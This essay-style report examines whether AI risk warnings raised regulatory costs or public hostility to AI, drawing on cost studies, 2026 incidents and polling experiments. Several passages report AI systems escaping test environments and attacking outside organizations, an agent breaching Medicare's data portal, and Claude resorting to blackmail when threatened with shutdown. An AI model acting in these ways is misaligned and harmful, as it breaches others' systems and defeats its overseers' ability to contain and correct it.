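The most widely quoted estimate of the AI Act's cost came from Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a sister organization of ITIF. In 2021 he used figures from a study for the European Commission to calculate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on that study objected that he had taken a worst-case figure, meant for high-risk systems at companies with none of the required safeguards in place, and applied it too widely.

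Mueller's estimate was also for the 2021 draft. Negotiators added the duties on systemic risk two years later, so even if his estimate had been right, it would not have included the cost of rules against catastrophe.

Economists have found better evidence on Europe's privacy law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store before and after the law took effect in 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. The researchers measured what happened instead of predicting it, and they did not work for the industry. Some of the lost apps probably had few users or misused personal data, so the figures don't measure how much consumers lost. But they show that a rule with reasonable aims can have large side effects, as Etzioni and Atkinson feared.

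Companies have delayed AI products in Europe as well. Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator delayed Google's chatbot Bard there until July 2023, months after its American release. Privacy rules also delayed Meta's AI assistant, and Apple blamed a competition law when it held back AI features for iPhones in 2024. None of the companies blamed rules about catastrophic risk.

There is much less evidence on SB 53, which took effect only in January 2026. It probably adds little cost for the main companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety plans before California required them to. Nobody can measure what SB 1047 would have cost, and predictions by its supporters and opponents depended heavily on how they expected courts to interpret "reasonable care".

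If SB 53 costs ten companies $10 million a year each, which is probably an overestimate, it would pay for itself by preventing one billion-dollar catastrophe every ten years. Someone who thinks such catastrophes are very unlikely, or that publishing a safety plan prevents none of them, should still consider the money wasted. But $100 million a year would be a tiny part of what the industry spends, and it seems unlikely to slow AI down noticeably.

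Investors may expect future rules to be more expensive. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the American elections of November 2026, partly because of worries that the new Congress would slow AI development. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, also mentioned fears that spending on AI would not pay off. The fall is weak evidence about the cost of risk warnings, because the effects of these two concerns would be hard to separate and Democrats were planning bills about electricity prices as well as safety.

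Some people who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously don't want heavy rules now. LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, argues that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while quickly building the institutions and legal powers they might need later. It thinks some policies could improve safety considerably without slowing innovation much. SB 53's reporting rules look like an attempt at that kind of policy.

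### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office had decided the documents the companies had published voluntarily were not enough.

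The Commission could demand answers because its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had begun on August 2. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The law exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents that happened during testing.

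These incidents count against Ng's argument about the electric motor. The models did the damage while their developers were testing them, before anyone had put them into a product. A rule that covered only uses of AI might not have applied to the breaches. The AI Act does regulate models, but it might not apply to the breaches either, because of the uncertainty over its research exemption.

Australia responded even more directly to an incident. In June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The government did not hear about the breach until September. On November 10 the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". Companies would have to meet safety and security standards, allow independent checks of their models and report incidents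 quickly.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One was to consider a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Another was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

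Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident completely unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor. The delay of about three months is a good reason for a reporting rule, and a small breach can reveal a weakness that would matter more elsewhere. A harsh law after a small harm is therefore not necessarily the overreaction that researchers feared. The criminal offense is more debatable, and its burden will depend on what courts accept as reasonable steps. Australia was already moving toward stricter rules before it learned of the breach, according to The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026), so the incident sped up a policy that had other causes.

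SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because a loss of control generally has to cause death or injury to count as a critical safety incident under that law. Lawmakers wrote it with catastrophe in mind, so they left out many of the smaller failures that regulators could learn from.

In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that AI will top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas about how companies test and monitor their models. But the campaign issues it lists are job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Democrats' plans include independent testing of advanced models and clearer liability, which are close to what people who warned about AI risk have wanted. In October, Democratic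 committee leaders asked five companies to report cases in which AI tools did things their designers had not intended.

Trump opposes mandatory rules and could veto any of these bills. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats have 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, so an override would need at least 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate if everyone voted. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a danger in members' appetite for "heavy-handed" regulation and hopes the threat of a veto will lead to lighter rules. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

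Incidents probably did more than new warnings to make governments act in 2026, as Russell and Tegmark had predicted in 2015 when they said failures of control would slow AI. The warnings still mattered, because the Commission was using powers European lawmakers wrote soon after the 2023 letters. Without those powers, it could have asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches but would have had much less leverage if they refused to answer.

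## Did risk warnings turn the public against AI?

Risk warnings make many people more worried about AI, at least right after they read or hear them. There is much less evidence that warnings caused the widespread hostility to AI in 2025 and 2026. Opposition in those years was mostly about jobs, electricity bills, children and the companies that make AI.

### How hostile was the public?

In a poll published in November 2025, the public relations firm Edelman (2025) asked people in five countries how they felt about the growing use of AI. They answered on a five-point scale, and Edelman counted the top two points as embracing AI and the bottom two as rejecting it.

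| Country | Reject growing use of AI | Embrace it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 49% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 18% |
| Germany | 42% | 16% |
| Brazil | 24% | 35% |
| China | 10% | 54% |

About a third of Americans neither embraced nor rejected AI's growing use. Some of those who rejected it probably used AI themselves. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* describes Americans as souring on AI while finding more reasons to use it. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 48% of respondents would rather avoid AI and 41% were afraid of it, but more expected to use it in future (43%) than not (26%).

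Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, according to a survey by the polling company Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026). Young adults' views changed most. They became more skeptical about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs.

The most visible opposition was to data centers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who wants stronger AI safeguards, reports more than 800 American community groups fighting data centers, in 49 states. The number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. By the essay's figures, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in early 2026. In a Gallup poll that May, seven in ten Americans opposed a data center near their community.

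AI also came up in the midterm elections of November 2026. WilmerHale's list of campaign issues, from jobs to chatbots, did not include loss of control or extinction. The list is more useful than the Democrats' victory for judging hostility to AI, because candidates usually talk about what they think voters care about, while people vote for many reasons.

### The people who blamed the warnings

Andrew Ng made the most direct case against the warnings in a 2025 letter to readers of his newsletter, *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*. He cited Edelman's American figures and wrote that hype about AI's danger "has done real damage to trust in our field". He thought much of the hype came from leading AI companies comparing their technology to nuclear weapons to make it seem extraordinarily powerful. He expected distrust to slow AI adoption, block projects such as data centers and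 lead to laws that hamper development. Researchers had feared similar consequences ten years earlier, along with an AI winter.

Ng also blamed journalists, citing a *60 Minutes* report on an Anthropic experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. He wrote that skilled researchers had worked hard to push the system into a corner, but news coverage led many people to think that it had behaved this way naturally. His complaint about the coverage is fair, though it would have been less reassuring after the unintended breaches of 2026.

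His evidence for the effect on trust was thin. Edelman found that 70% of Americans who rarely used AI cited trust as an issue, while 55% cited lack of motivation and access, and 12% cited feeling intimidated. But these figures don't show that warnings about extinction caused the distrust. People can also distrust AI because it makes mistakes, collects their data or is sold by a company they dislike.

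By March 2026 Ng was less worried about those warnings. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that the extinction message had "largely failed" and that "our community beat it back". He now worried more that campaigners would turn people against AI by talking about warfare, the environment, jobs and children. This letter and his earlier one could both be right if the warnings made people distrust AI without making them campaign against it. But the study he cited in 2026 was about what makes people campaign, so it cannot show that the warnings damaged trust.

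Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected mainly to tone. At his company's conference in March 2026, he was asked how Anthropic could have handled its contract negotiations with the Pentagon better. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he answered, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). Atkinson had drawn much the same distinction in 2016. The distinction is hard to apply because a warning about human extinction will frighten some people however calm its tone.

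Both men had something to gain from public enthusiasm. Nvidia sells the chips that data centers need. Ng invests in startups, and his company DeepLearning.AI offers AI training, which he recommended as part of the remedy for distrust. But he also told his readers to take deepfakes, bias and other real harms seriously.

Yann LeCun complained in 2023 that scaremongering was hurting people. That could be true even if the public as a whole ignored the warnings. An attack on Sam Altman's home in 2026 made the question more urgent, and people disputed whether risk warnings were partly to blame. One attacker's motives are almost no evidence of public opinion, but they could matter to anyone deciding how to word a warning, since a message that has no effect on millions of people may still reach someone who is ready to be violent.

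### What happens when people read a warning?

In experiments, warnings fairly consistently raise people's estimates of the danger. The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes a test in which 500 American and Dutch adults each saw a news article or video about the risk from AI, such as CNN's video report on Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction than before, or named it for the first time.

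The Observatory campaigns to make people more aware of such risks, and its test had no control group. Everyone answered the same questions before and after seeing a warning, so some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the researchers wanted.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In two of the experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The evidence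 was weaker when the researchers used a ten-point scale.

People in all the groups still thought immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, were more likely than a catastrophe. Reading about catastrophe did not consistently make them less concerned about those harms. This counts against Etzioni's 2017 complaint that Musk was distracting people from AI's effects on jobs and weapons, at least for the public. Warnings could still distract lawmakers, who have limited time.

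People who think AI could cause a catastrophe aren't necessarily hostile to it, and might still welcome it in hospitals. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing for hostility in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found that it made little difference. To check that reading could change views at all, they also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, the comparison that Ng had complained about.

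Afterwards the 97 readers rated AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. For the effect on society, the Bayes factor was 147,324, meaning that the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. This is overwhelming evidence that views changed, but it doesn't measure how much they changed.

This is good evidence for Ng's claim that alarming material can hurt AI's reputation, but weaker evidence that warnings about extinction in particular are to blame, because the excerpts also covered other serious harms. It was unclear whether the readers had become more worried about losing control of AI, which is surprising if that fear changed their view of AI. The researchers questioned the readers within a single session, so nobody knows whether they felt the same a month later.

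A live talk can also change minds. Nate Soares, who had argued with Atkinson in 2015, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 audience members' answers before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

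Most people who go to an evening talk with that title are already interested in the subject, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The results suggest that newcomers are the easiest to persuade, but don't show how the wider public would respond.

Warnings may also increase support for regulation. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate found that a three-minute article on superintelligence made readers more supportive of federal rules for AI. None of these experiments reported an effect on support for research funding, which was Atkinson's main worry and one of Etzioni's.

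### Do warnings make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages about AI would get people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes:

- jobs;
- children;
- weapons of mass destruction;
- inequality;
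- mental health;
- existential risk.

Each participant answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers combined thousands of these choices to rank the messages, so the ranking didn't depend on people using a rating scale in the same way.

Of the six topics, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The messages about children were the most consistent, while a single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health.

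The ranking cannot show that warnings about extinction have no effect. If a message about jobs persuaded 40 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction persuaded 20, the extinction message would rank lower but would still have persuaded 20 people. To measure that effect, the researchers would have needed a group who read no message.

Ng cited a large British study with a similar result, which he found through the blog AI Panic. Reletter's *AI PANIC* lists a post on the blog about a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*. This is probably the trial that Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental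 harm scored 100 on the group's index, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction came last in both trials, but jobs did much worse in the British trial than in the American one, so the order of the other themes may depend on the country, the wording or the choice of themes. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental harm, and the British trial had no separate category for children.

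The researchers had a stake in the results. Two of the four who wrote the American study work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues for mobilizing the public to demand AI regulation. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately and offered to advise at least two advocacy groups on their messages. Both groups of researchers could benefit from finding that campaigners needed new messages. But the finding was unflattering to many of the campaigners they wanted to help, who had made extinction their main argument.

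Protest turnout suggests the same thing. The campaign group PauseAI held its biggest protest about extinction risk in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes less effort than going to a protest, and the residents had a specific project they could stop.

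These results are about action, but a backlash can take other forms. Somebody who hears that AI may kill everyone could feel helpless and do nothing about the risk, but still stop using AI or tell a pollster they reject it. The message tests are therefore good evidence that fear of extinction did not produce the data center protests, but weaker evidence about the attitudes Edelman measured.

### Could years of warnings have had a slow effect?

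An experiment in which people read one article cannot rule out a gradual effect from years of coverage. Hou and colleagues made this point about their own finding on humanlike language, and it also applies to risk warnings. Even a tiny change in each reader could add up if millions of people kept hearing the same thing.

If the effect did build up that way, it was still small by early 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory reported asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. More than 90% did not mention AI, robots or anything similar, although Musk and Hawking had issued their warnings more than eight years earlier.

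The average estimate of 13.5% in the group's experiment also suggests that the effects of separate warnings do not simply add up. Earlier research had found that about half of such an effect tends to last. If each warning permanently added half of the 6.8 points that the group measured, ten warnings would add 34 points. Either most people had seen very few warnings by then, or later warnings had less effect.

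The evidence since 2023 is contradictory. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that the share was holding steady. The essay on extinction risk says such concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's own survey of more than 10,000 people. The polls may have asked different questions, but in both accounts concern did not grow in the years when the warnings were most prominent.

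Gallup's results also weaken the case for blaming the warnings. American attitudes to AI improved for two years after the extinction statement of May 2023, then worsened in 2026. A delayed effect is possible, but the delay would need explaining.

People can also accept a warning without giving it much thought. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet when pollsters asked people to rank the world's problems, AI came below war, climate change and unemployment. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, which found that extreme pessimism was not the norm and that Americans were generally positive about AI.

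Differences between countries give some support to the idea that warnings turned the public against AI, though general caution in rich countries probably explains more of the pattern. Morning Consult found that distrust was almost entirely concentrated in the rich English-speaking countries, and most of the famous warnings were in English. But in Edelman's poll, Germans were nearly as likely as the British to reject the growing use of AI, and Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reported that French, Dutch and Swedish respondents rejected it too. Edelman also found that people in developed countries tend to wait until any new technology is well established.

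The warnings of 2026 may matter more than earlier ones because they reached people in new ways and often came from inside the industry. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on how to warn their audiences about rogue AI. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A warning from Jacob Coxon went viral in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team working on alignment at Anthropic, publicly backed it and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026).

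The effect of these warnings will be hard to isolate. The July letter followed the escape of OpenAI's models, so someone who became more worried that summer could have been reacting to the letter, the escape or both.

### Other reasons to dislike AI

Many people worry about their jobs. In the King's College London survey, 57% of the British public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, and 69% of workers worried about the economic effects of losing jobs to AI. Edelman found that even among high earners in the United States, close to half felt economically vulnerable because of AI. Young Americans are often looking for a first job, which may help explain why their attitudes worsened most in Gallup's survey.

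Warnings about jobs don't necessarily change minds either. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* describes an experiment in which political scientists told Americans that AI might automate work from nursing to software engineering as early as 2026. Most did not change their minds about when automation would affect them or what the government should do. People may come to worry about their jobs over several years, through their own work, friends and the news, which a short experiment would miss. Worries about extinction could develop the same way, but fewer people have had any experience that would make them worry about it.

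Opponents of data centers have more immediate complaints, including higher water and electricity bills, constant noise, spoiled landscapes and decisions that enrich people far away. The essayist who collected the figures supports the protesters and wants them to become allies of the AI safety movement, but says that none of them are protesting against AI in the abstract. That claim is probably too strong for a movement of more than 800 groups, but it is a significant concession because evidence that the protesters feared superintelligence would have helped the essayist's case.

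Concern about children rose quickly after specific tragedies. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread of suicides connected with chatbots. Searches measure curiosity rather than hostility, but the timing suggests that these deaths made people think about regulation in a way the extinction statement had not.

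Psychology may explain part of the difference. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story made readers more concerned, but stories about an identifiable victim had a larger effect than stories with statistics. Parents can imagine a child who has died as their own, but human extinction has no individual victim yet.

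Distrust of technology companies was also growing. American trust in AI companies fell from 50% to 35% in the five years to 2024, according to Axios. Over a slightly longer period, the share of countries in Edelman's research where technology was the most trusted industry fell from 90% to half. Warnings about AI are unlikely to explain all of that decline, because it affected the technology industry in general. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

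Warnings and distrust of companies are hard to separate fully. When the head of an AI company says the technology could kill everyone and then keeps building it, listeners may conclude that the company is reckless, or that it is exaggerating to impress investors. Either conclusion could make them distrust the company, even if they never believed the warning. Pollsters could look for this effect by asking people who distrust AI companies whether they have heard such statements and what they made of them.
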